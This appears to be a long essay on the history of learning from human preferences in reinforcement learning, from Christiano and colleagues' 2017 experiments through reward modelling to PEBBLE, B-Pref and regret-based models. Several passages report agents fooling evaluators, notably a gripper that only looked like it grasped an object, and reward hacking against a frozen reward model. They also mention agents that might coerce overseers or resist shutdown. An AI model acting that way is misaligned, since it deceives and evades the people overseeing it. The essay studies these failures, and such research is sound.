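| Atari games, for comparison | Program | Up to 5,500 or more | 3 |
| Ablations, robots | Program | 700 | 5 |
| Ablations, Atari | Program | About 5,500 | 3 |

Each result with human answers on the standard tasks comes from a single run, while the program's results are averages over several runs. Repeating the same deep reinforcement learning experiment can give quite different results, so a small gap between the human curve and the others is weak evidence of a real difference.

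The contractors did not know the tasks or the algorithm, but they had precise instructions. For the one-legged robot Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by the centre's height. For the Atari games, they first played for five minutes. As in the TAMER experiments, people were conveying a goal that was already written down.

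### The results on robots and games

On the robot tasks, training on 700 answers from the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though it was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the four-legged Ant, training on human answers worked considerably better than training on the program's. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved useful. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus didn't work as well.

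With 1,400 answers from the program, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, since the answers contain no information beyond what is in the reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so guides the agent better. A reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version of the paper mentions two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and the bonus for random behaviour. If either is right, the advantage came from the learner's settings rather than the preferences.

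The Atari games were harder. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close but took longer. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they learned a good deal but never reached its level.

Human answers were usually as useful as the same number of answers from the program, or slightly less useful. Often they were about as useful as a set of program answers 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues listed several possible reasons. Contractors make mistakes, and two contractors working on the same run may disagree. Contractors also worked irregular hours, so many answers could come from one short stretch of training.

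In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never learned to get past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing in this game. In Enduro, human answers led to better play than the ordinary learner achieved with the game's own score. That score rises only when the player overtakes another car, which an agent rarely does by chance. The contractors preferred any progress towards overtaking, so the agent got useful feedback much earlier. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well from the score alone, so human answers gave an advantage over the ordinary learner but not over DQN.

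### Three behaviours without a reward function

The researchers also taught agents three behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 answers to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background still confused it.

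*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one learned from a hand-written reward. The researchers spent two hours writing that reward, which multiplies the speed of the backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and a few other quantities. The robot trained on it did flip, but OpenAI considered the result much less elegant. The comparison omits the simulated experience needed for training, which was about 70 hours for the version with human feedback.

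These demonstrations come closest to the method's purpose, but they are also the weakest evidence. The people who designed the algorithm gave the feedback, judged the outcome from videos, and chose which behaviours to show.

### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano's group removed or replaced parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out how much each contributed. A program gave all the answers in these experiments, so the results do not show how the changes would affect people.

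The most serious failures occurred when all the questions came before the agent had learned anything. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contain little evidence about winning.

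Daniel, Viering and colleagues had foreseen this problem in *Active Reward Learning* (2014), which used a reward model learned from human ratings to teach a robot to grasp objects. They argued that training the reward model only on attempts from the initial policy could not be enough, because those attempts would include no good examples. The policy and the reward model therefore had to develop together.

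Choosing questions by disagreement did not always help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had suspected in 2016 that careful selection might not be worth the effort.

On the robot tasks, comparing single images instead of clips would have required many more answers to get the same result. A longer clip is more informative than a shorter one, but less informative per frame. People also need some time to understand what they are looking at. Cutting clips to less than one or two seconds saved hardly any of their time, so Christiano and his co-authors chose that length.

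In this test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, learning from these scores worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

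Daniel and colleagues had chosen ratings because a comparison conveys only one bit, while psychology experiments suggested that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a simple stimulus, or 3 to 15 distinct levels. Christiano's group found that people were much more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them. In the ablation, the program's scores contained no errors and still worked worse than comparisons on the robots, which is a separate reason to prefer comparisons.

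The researchers also tried using a single reward model instead of three and removing the penalty on large weights, but did not comment on the results.

### Inherited and new parts

Most parts of the method have a clear predecessor:

| Part | Earlier version | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a score from comparisons, then train a policy on it | Akrour and colleagues | Deep networks for both the score and the policy |
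| Compare short clips | Wilson and colleagues | The two clips usually start from different states |
| Formula for the person's choice | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | A fixed 10 per cent chance of a random answer |
| Give each step a reward and add them up | Programming by Feedback; Wirth's 2016 method | The reward can come straight from screen images |
| Ask where the learner is uncertain | Wilson and colleagues; Daniel and colleagues | Disagreement among three networks |
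| Keep asking during training | Akrour and colleagues; Daniel and colleagues | The agent does not wait for the answers |
| Policy learner | Evolutionary search and other methods for small policies | A2C and TRPO, both published before |
| Judges without technical training | TAMER | Paid contractors, thousands of answers per task |

Larger networks and harder tasks made most of the changes in the right-hand column necessary. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler reward model than a deep network would have been enough for the robot tasks, whose true rewards were simple formulas, at most quadratic. They needed the deep network for Atari and for behaviours whose reward nobody knew.

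### How the researchers credited earlier work

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows Wilson's. They cited Daniel for the choice of questions. They also noted that TAMER learns a reward function from human feedback, though in much simpler settings. The conference version adds that TAMER uses ratings and requires a person to watch the agent as it acts.

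"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" distinguishes its work from Akrour's mainly by the size of the tasks. Akrour's tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of states, while the 2017 tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or used whole screen images. The paper also says that Akrour could assume a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. This description fits the pole-balancing task in Programming by Feedback better than it fits APRIL, which formed its features automatically. Akrour and colleagues stressed that these features required no knowledge of the task.

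"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" criticizes Wilson's method for assuming a target policy of a simple form and for never having been tested with answers from a real person. Both criticisms are correct, and the use of real people's answers is an important difference between the 2017 experiments and most earlier preference research.

Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as scale: they had made human feedback work with deep networks and taught agents far more complicated behaviour than earlier researchers had. OpenAI made the same claim in one sentence of its announcement, writing that others had explored learning from human feedback before and that the new work scaled it up. That sentence links to four earlier works without naming them, so someone who read only the announcement would not have seen the names Akrour, Wilson or TAMER.

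NIPS accepted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), but the published reviews show that reviewers disagreed about how much scaling up was worth. One recommended acceptance and predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention. Another called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, with no major difficulties to overcome. The third found the contribution "rather incremental" and too close to existing work, particularly Wirth's 2016 method.

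The two critical reviews describe the algorithm largely correctly. But a list of its parts doesn't show whether they will work together at a much larger scale, and the earlier results gave little reason to expect that they would. Akrour and Wilson used search and sampling procedures suited to policies with few parameters. The Pong failure shows that a learned reward can go badly wrong even when every answer is correct. The evidence that comparisons from paid strangers could train a deep network at a reasonable cost was new, and it came more from the experiments than from the algorithm.

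### The survey's view

The survey by Wirth and colleagues lists the method in a table of fifteen rows, with a column for special requirements such as a known model of the environment, a policy with few parameters or a limited set of actions. Only Wirth's 2016 method and the method of Christiano's group have no entry in that column. This supports the reviewer who thought the two were close, at least in what they require.

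Wirth and colleagues credit the deep reward model with greatly improving scalability and allowing more complex utility functions than a weighted sum. They also note that the agents beat ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks. But they object to the number of preferences the method needs. They call the Atari games and simulated robots "more complex toy domains", and suggest either making the older methods work on larger problems or getting the deep networks to learn from fewer preferences.

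The 2017 method needed far more answers than the 5 to 40 that some other methods used. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour but used less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were so short. Five hours of answers for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of answers further.

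Each side was right about the users it was considering. A company that trains one agent can easily pay for five hours of labelling, but someone who wants to teach a household robot a new chore will not answer 5,500 questions. Akrour had this second kind of user in mind when he later called even 500 unrealistic.

### Clips with different starting states

The survey and the 2017 paper contradict each other on whether any algorithm can handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Wirth and colleagues write that they know of none that can, and they list this among the open problems. But Christiano and colleagues state in a footnote that their clips almost never start from the same state, because they could not put the agent into an arbitrary state as Wilson and colleagues had done. They admit that this makes the answers harder to interpret, but say that their algorithm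 overcomes the difficulty. The survey cites their paper many times without mentioning this. Wirth and colleagues added the paper to the survey at a late stage and may have left an older statement unchanged.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the answers serve different purposes. Suppose the person prefers a clip of a table with two dirty plates to a clip of a table with ten. The answer shows little about which policy is better, but it is useful evidence about the reward. It suggests that fewer dirty plates are better, which the agent can act on from any starting state. The 2017 method learns only the reward from the answers, and uses reinforcement learning to find which actions lead to good states.

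This works as long as people judge what happens in the clip and not what led up to it or what will probably follow. The Atari instructions therefore told contractors not to worry about how the agent got into its situation, even if it had more lives left or was on a higher level. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat its play as average.

It is unclear how well people can follow such instructions. One of the NIPS reviewers suspected that they respond to something like value, the total reward they expect from a situation, instead of the reward at that moment. In Pong, someone may prefer a clip in which the ball is about to get past the opponent, although no one has scored yet. The reward model would then learn to give reward for being about to score. This can help early in training, as it did when contractors favoured any progress towards overtaking in Enduro.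 But an agent rewarded for being close to success may learn to stay there, like the simulated cyclist that kept riding in loops. Wirth and colleagues suggest correcting for the expected value of the starting state, so that a clip counts as good only if it goes better than expected from that state.

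## What the safety framing added

Researchers use the word "safety" for two different aims. One is to prevent damage while an agent is still learning, which Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration. Their example was a cleaning robot that should try out ways of mopping but must never push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems in their 2016 paper. Knox and Stone had this aim in mind when they developed TAMER.

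The other aim is to make a capable system pursue what people intend. The danger that it will pursue something else remains after the agent has finished learning, and can grow as the agent improves. If a robot's reward depends only on moving a box across a room, a skilled robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is slightly faster.

A method can help with one aim and not the other. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presented its algorithm as progress on the second aim, but the algorithm starts with random behaviour and needs millions of steps of practice, which is harmless only in a game or simulator.

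### The safety argument in the 2017 texts

Christiano and colleagues begin with the difficulty of writing a reward for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. They link this to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities; the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2016 article "Should we fear supersmart robots?"; and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

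"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also differs from earlier work in its vocabulary. The person who gives feedback is a "trainer" in the TAMER papers and an "expert" in most preference research. The 2017 paper calls this person an "overseer" and says in its abstract that the method reduces the "cost of human oversight".

In the first sentence of its announcement, OpenAI wrote that one step towards safe AI is to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions", since a goal that is slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI credited DeepMind's safety team, described the work as typical of its own safety team and invited readers to apply for a job there.

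### Christiano's essays and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Christiano had worked out much of this argument on his AI control blog, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists under 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave the blog a grant. Several of the essays on the blog concern reward engineering, the problem of designing rewards so that an agent that learns to collect them behaves well.

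The essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, overseen by a person, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano hoped that mistakes would do less harm in such a system than in one that pursues a goal. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users.

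Like Arthur, a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. But it predicts a key press that a person makes within a second or so, whereas Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, possibly with the help of assistants and powerful computers. The 2017 agent is less like Arthur than a TAMER agent is, because it learns to maximise predicted reward over time, which would count as goal-directed behaviour in Christiano's essay.

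A closer source for the design of the 2017 method is another of Christiano's essays, *Efficient feedback*. In its example, a system answers questions and a person rates each answer. Old ratings soon become less useful because the answers change as the system learns, and new ratings are expensive. Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the question-answering system. He also recommended asking people about the most informative cases.

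It leaves open whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them, but it mentions an advantage of comparisons. People expect more of a system as it improves, so a scale of scores needs constant adjustment, while "this answer is better than that one" keeps its meaning. Knox and Stone had run into the same problem when trainers raised their standards. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano proposed training an agent directly from a learned comparison of two trajectories, and discussed how this would affect Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning.

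"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned these ideas into a plan for experiments. Amodei and colleagues gave the name "scalable oversight" to the problem of training an agent when a proper evaluation takes too much time or effort to repeat often. A cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. During training, the designer has to use an easier check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to satisfy only that check.

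To train agents with limited human oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mainly proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well in all of them. One way to do this is to train a model to predict the missing rewards. The paper suggested starting with a simple task such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes, and then moving on to Atari games. If the agent needed few enough rewards, a person could supply them, perhaps for robot locomotion. The preferences paper used both Atari games and simulated robot locomotion a year later.

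The plan drew on academic research, citing Daniel's work on robot grasping for the idea of predicting rewards from human feedback. The safety literature therefore supplied a reason for the 2017 experiments and a rough outline of them, but at least one part of that outline came from earlier work in robotics.

It is harder to say what the safety purpose changed in practice. Five possible contributions are the choice of tasks, the effort to save human time, the attention to agents that fool their evaluators, the plans for more capable systems, and the people and computing power that companies committed.

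### Tasks that people can judge but not specify

OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The first of the 2017 paper's four aims is to solve tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. The researchers saw such tasks as examples of a larger problem, and the paper ends with the hope that powerful systems will work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

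But university researchers had also chosen tasks because their rewards were hard to write, such as Akrour's robot swarms and Kupcsik's handovers of a water bottle. The handover is arguably a better example than the 2017 paper's backflip, because OpenAI did manage to write a reward for the backflip. In that paper, only the three demonstrations lacked a known reward function.

Later safety work examined the assumption behind such tasks more closely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It also describes an exception: if a system answers a hard question with a bare "yes", checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Requiring the system to explain its answer helps, because a person can usually check an explanation more easily than come up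 with one.

### Human time as the quantity to reduce

Earlier preference researchers usually counted judgments, while Christiano and colleagues also counted hours and dollars. They rejected methods like COACH for their tasks because agents trained with these methods learn only while a person is giving feedback, and an Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play.

Researchers can want to save people's time without being concerned about safety. APRIL chose its questions so that the expert could answer fewer of them. Anyone who wanted to use human feedback in deep reinforcement learning would have had to reduce the amount of it, whatever their purpose. Amodei and colleagues themselves expected semi-supervised reinforcement learning to be useful "independent of its relevance to safety".

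The safety literature added an argument about competition between methods. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano wrote that training with more human involvement tends to be easier to control, but is at a disadvantage because it costs more than methods that need less. Leike and colleagues made low cost a requirement for the same reason. If an agent that follows its user's intentions is more expensive to train or performs worse, developers have an incentive to build one that doesn't. Akrour's concern was that users would not put up with a method that asked too many questions. Christiano and Leike were also concerned that developers might replace such a method with something more dangerous.

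### Agents that fool the evaluator

OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Unlike an ordinary mistake in the reward model, this failure can occur even when the model predicts people's answers perfectly. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on the screen, people will choose each about half the time, so the model will give both the same reward. The agent then learns whichever is easier, which is probably the fake. More answers of the same kind would not help, because the evaluators still could not tell the two grasps apart.

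Most earlier preference methods did not allow for the agent learning to cause the expert's mistakes. Akrour's and Wilson's models of the expert include random mistakes, which are more frequent when two behaviours are hard to tell apart. Random mistakes average out over many answers, but mistakes the agent has learned to cause do not, because they all favour the same behaviour.

*Approval directed agents* had warned in general terms that a human overseer might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent trying to maximise his approval might find and take those actions. Amodei and colleagues went further, warning that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm the person whose feedback determines its reward.

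However, the gripper is a single anecdote. OpenAI's announcement does not say how often the trick appeared or how many evaluators it fooled, and the main text of the 2017 paper doesn't mention it. The white lines were a repair for one scene, and the algorithm itself has no defence against the trick because it models human error only as a fixed 10 per cent chance of a random answer.

Agents can also exploit mistakes that the reward model makes by itself, and the evidence for this is better. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment from a 2018 paper by Ibarz and colleagues. The researchers froze the best fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. Fresh feedback can correct such failures, because a person who sees the new behaviour will reject it. Christiano and colleagues had given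 this as one reason to keep asking people for feedback throughout training.

Of the five candidates, this attention to deceptive behaviour owes the most to safety research. University researchers knew that agents exploit badly designed rewards, as in Wirth's example of a vacuum cleaner that hides dirt from its own camera. Safety researchers were more concerned with agents that could fool the person judging them.

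### A programme for more capable systems

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano used "scalability" to mean that a system should reliably become more helpful as it becomes more capable. When Wirth and colleagues praised the scalability of deep reward models, they meant that the models could handle larger tasks. A method can be scalable in their sense but not in Christiano's if more capable agents are also better at fooling people.

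Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a research programme around Christiano's sense of the word. They wanted methods that would still work for agents with superhuman abilities in many fields, and regarded anything less as a stopgap. They proposed an approach they called reward modelling, in which a reward model learns the user's intentions from feedback and a reinforcement learning agent learns how to satisfy them. The 2017 method has the same structure, but reward modelling also allows other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations.

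Leike and his co-authors hoped that reward modelling would solve a class of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off or that cheat when nobody is watching. They argue that a suitable reward function must exist. It would give a reward every few steps only if the agent's history so far is one in which it behaves as intended. If such histories are possible, an agent that maximises this reward will behave well. But they acknowledge that this argument doesn't show that a neural network could learn the reward from a realistic amount of feedback.

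They list five challenges. All of them have a counterpart in earlier academic work:

| Challenge in 2018 | What can go wrong | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | An accurate reward model costs too much | Wirth and colleagues on the number of preferences needed |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model has to judge situations unlike any it has seen | Daniel's objection to training only on early attempts |
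| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward or interferes with how the computer calculates it | MacGlashan's simulated agent that kept collecting approval |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake is too harmful, as when a cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient | Knox and Stone on crashes during learning |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent fails to learn the right behaviour | Wirth and colleagues on good utility functions that lead to poor policies |

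Safety in the older sense, avoiding damage while an agent learns, therefore returned as an unsolved problem in the new programme. Leike and colleagues note that an agent in the real world has to learn about dangerous states without visiting them.

The programme's most distinctive idea is recursive reward modelling, which is meant for tasks that people can't judge without help. For example, to train an agent to write a fantasy novel, a person would have to read a whole novel for every judgment. In recursive reward modelling, the person first trains simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and these agents then help the person judge the novels. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$, and the process can continue to harder and harder tasks.

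Leike and colleagues explain the potential gain with an analogy from complexity theory. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a computer extremely long, but anyone can quickly verify a proposed trip. A person without help can train an agent on problems like this, which have the form "there is an $x$ such that $\varphi(x)$ holds". With a helper, the form can be "there is an $x$ such that $\varphi(x,y)$ holds for every $y$". One agent might propose a plan $x$ and the other look for an objection $y$, so that the person only has to judge whether the objection is sound. Each further helper adds another "there is" or "for every" to the form.

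This depends on the helpers being good enough. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may change it in any way that improves its score elsewhere. Small errors in one agent's training may also lead to larger ones in the next. Leike and his co-authors leave open whether this can be prevented, and they say their proposal might fail. They consider only one agent with one user, and do not address whose preferences an agent should follow.

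The basic idea was already in Christiano's essays, where Arthur could advise Hugh or even oversee a more capable successor. The survey by Wirth's group lists nothing comparable among its open problems. Its aims were to make reinforcement learning work for more tasks and for people without technical training, and neither aim requires feedback on work that people can't evaluate. The safety purpose clearly changed the direction of research here, although the result in 2018 was a proposal, not a working method.

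### People and computing power

The June 2017 announcement said that OpenAI and DeepMind planned to keep working together on long-term AI safety. Several of the researchers kept working on safety. Three of the six who wrote the 2017 paper, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, also wrote the reward-modelling agenda. Christiano stayed at OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast.

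Computing power mattered less at first than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for about a day on a machine rented for around $700 a month, with 16 processors and one graphics card. A university laboratory could have paid for that. The companies' advantage in 2017 was probably experience with deep reinforcement learning.

Researchers outside safety teams also kept working on preferences. Akrour published on them in 2011 and was still doing so in 2024. The effect of the safety purpose is also hard to separate from the effect of the wealth of the companies that adopted it. A safety team gave human feedback a permanent place in two well-funded organisations, but both organisations also stood to gain from agents that could do useful work without a hand-written reward.

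### The method without the safety argument

The mathematics does not depend on any view about dangerous AI. The reward model would work the same way if its only purpose were to train better game characters.

The 2017 paper also contains a complete argument for the method that doesn't mention safety. Before discussing misaligned objectives, Christiano and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly on tasks with a well-specified reward, and write that overcoming this limit "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". Their four aims are to learn tasks that people can only recognise, to let non-experts teach, to handle large problems and to use little feedback. Wirth or Akrour could have written the same list. In the conclusion, Christiano and colleagues describe the work as a step towards practical applications.

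In their academic survey, Wirth and colleagues also give reward hacking as a reason to avoid hand-written rewards. They take this argument from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but treat reward hacking only as a difficulty in engineering rewards. They revised the survey as late as November 2017, so they may have added the citation before or after the preferences paper came out.

By the end of 2017, influence had run in both directions. Leike and colleagues continued this exchange in 2018, citing Knox and Stone, MacGlashan, Fürnkranz, Akrour and Wirth when they reviewed the ways a person can tell an agent what to do.

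## Academic research on preferences after 2017

By 2021, university researchers treated the 2017 method as the standard to improve on. Some kept its structure and tried to reduce the number of human comparisons it needed. Others questioned its assumption about what people judge when they compare two clips, or tried to prove how many comparisons a learner needs.

### PEBBLE and the number of answers

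Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, attributed much of the 2017 method's heavy use of feedback to the algorithms that trained its policy, A2C and TRPO. These are on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest experience and then discard it. Christiano's group had chosen them because they can handle a changing reward. Off-policy algorithms store and reuse old experience, so they need much less interaction with the environment, but the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model, so it can use an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).

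The second change concerns the start of training, when the agent moves at random and its clips give a person little to compare. A PEBBLE agent first practises for 10,000 steps without human feedback. In this phase its reward for reaching a state $s_t$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest of the states stored so far. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at distance 0.1 earns −2.30, so the agent learns to move in varied ways before anyone has to judge it.

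PEBBLE also favors comparisons where the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either clip. The 2017 method skipped such pairs if its three reward models all predicted even odds.

In the main tests, a program answered according to the true reward. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and his co-authors also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 answers it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a simulated robot arm. To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on a four-legged robot. Recalculating the old rewards helped a great deal, and the practice phase improved the result further. Choosing uncertain questions helped on this robot but not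 on the two easier ones.

The researchers gave all the human answers themselves. They taught the one-legged Hopper a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Another robot had earned the maximum score on a standard walking task while using only one leg, and they taught it to walk on both with 200 answers. As in 2017, the evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos that the method's designers chose.

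### A benchmark with imperfect teachers

According to the Wirth survey, results from different papers were usually not comparable. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded in *B-Pref* with a shared set of four tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm that presses a button or sweeps an object into place. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes *B-Pref* as the first benchmark for PbRL.

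A program gives the answers in B-Pref too, but it can imitate several human weaknesses:

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
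| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a 25-step clip, the myopic teacher gives the first step about 8 per cent of the weight it gives the last. An agent's score is its average return divided by the average return of an agent trained on the true reward.

PEBBLE did better than the reimplemented 2017 method in most of the tests. Both methods often did badly with the stochastic teacher and with the teacher that made mistakes. On the four-legged robot, a teacher that skipped questions or declared ties was more useful than one that always stated a preference.

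B-Pref gave researchers common tasks and a common score, which addresses one of the two problems raised in the survey. The other problem, the human effort needed to provide preferences, has been only partly solved. PEBBLE needed hundreds of answers on most tasks, compared with the 5 to 40 typical of the older methods, but it handled harder problems and didn't need hand-picked features.

Some recent methods need far fewer questions. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten, but the agent learns from previously recorded behaviour. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out which aspects of a task its earlier teaching covered poorly, asks about those, and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat the standard one by up to 30.8 per cent when few questions were asked.

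According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most preference research in robotics still takes its answers from a known reward function rather than from people, because human answers cost too much. This substitution can affect the results. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score across seven sets of recorded behaviour was 78.6 with a program's answers and 75.5 with people's, but the score on one walking task fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

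### Summed reward or regret

All of B-Pref's teachers judge a clip by the rewards within it, and the 2017 reward model assumes that people do the same. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that real people judge clips differently. W. Bradley Knox had developed TAMER with Peter Stone, a co-author of this paper, and both projects depend on interpreting a person's signal about the agent's behaviour.

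Researchers usually assume that people compare clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. If $d$ is the first clip's sum minus the second's, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability $\text{logistic}(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$.

Knox and his co-authors proposed that people compare regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

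$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the expected returns in the advantage formula that MacGlashan's group used for COACH, but calculated for the best policy instead of the agent's current one. Each term, $V^* - Q^*$, is therefore an advantage with its sign reversed, which is the expected return lost by taking the action.

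Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first clip has zero regret. The second leaves the robot seven steps from the goal, so the robot will lose at least 9 points in total instead of 5, and the clip's regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip.

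The models can also predict opposite choices. One clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. A reviewer of the 2017 paper had raised a similar worry.

Knox and colleagues also proved that regret is more informative in principle. If people judge by regret and compare every possible pair of clips infinitely often, their answers are enough to identify the optimal policies. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the optimal actions are the ones in the top-ranked clips.

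Preferences based on partial return, the total reward in a clip, may not be enough to identify the best policy. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10. But someone who always picks the clip with the higher total will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Collecting more of these answers therefore can't determine whether the agent should gamble. It would help if the person sometimes picked the clip with the lower total, because the frequency of these errors indicates how far apart the rewards are.

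Another failure can happen whether or not people's answers are perfect. If the robot in the first example gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, comparisons of equally long clips would have the same results, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Christiano's group and others made every episode the same length.

To test the models on people, they recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically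 gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return about 54 per cent. The regret model described people's choices better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained.

With samples of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model, but with 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than acting at random without them.

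This was one small game, and the participants knew its rewards. Regret is also much harder to calculate than a sum of rewards, because it depends on the best policy for each reward function the program considers. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and Sikchi (2023) avoided this calculation. Under a standard assumption about random exploration, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. They replaced the advantages in the regret model with these log-probabilities, so they could fit a policy directly to the answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

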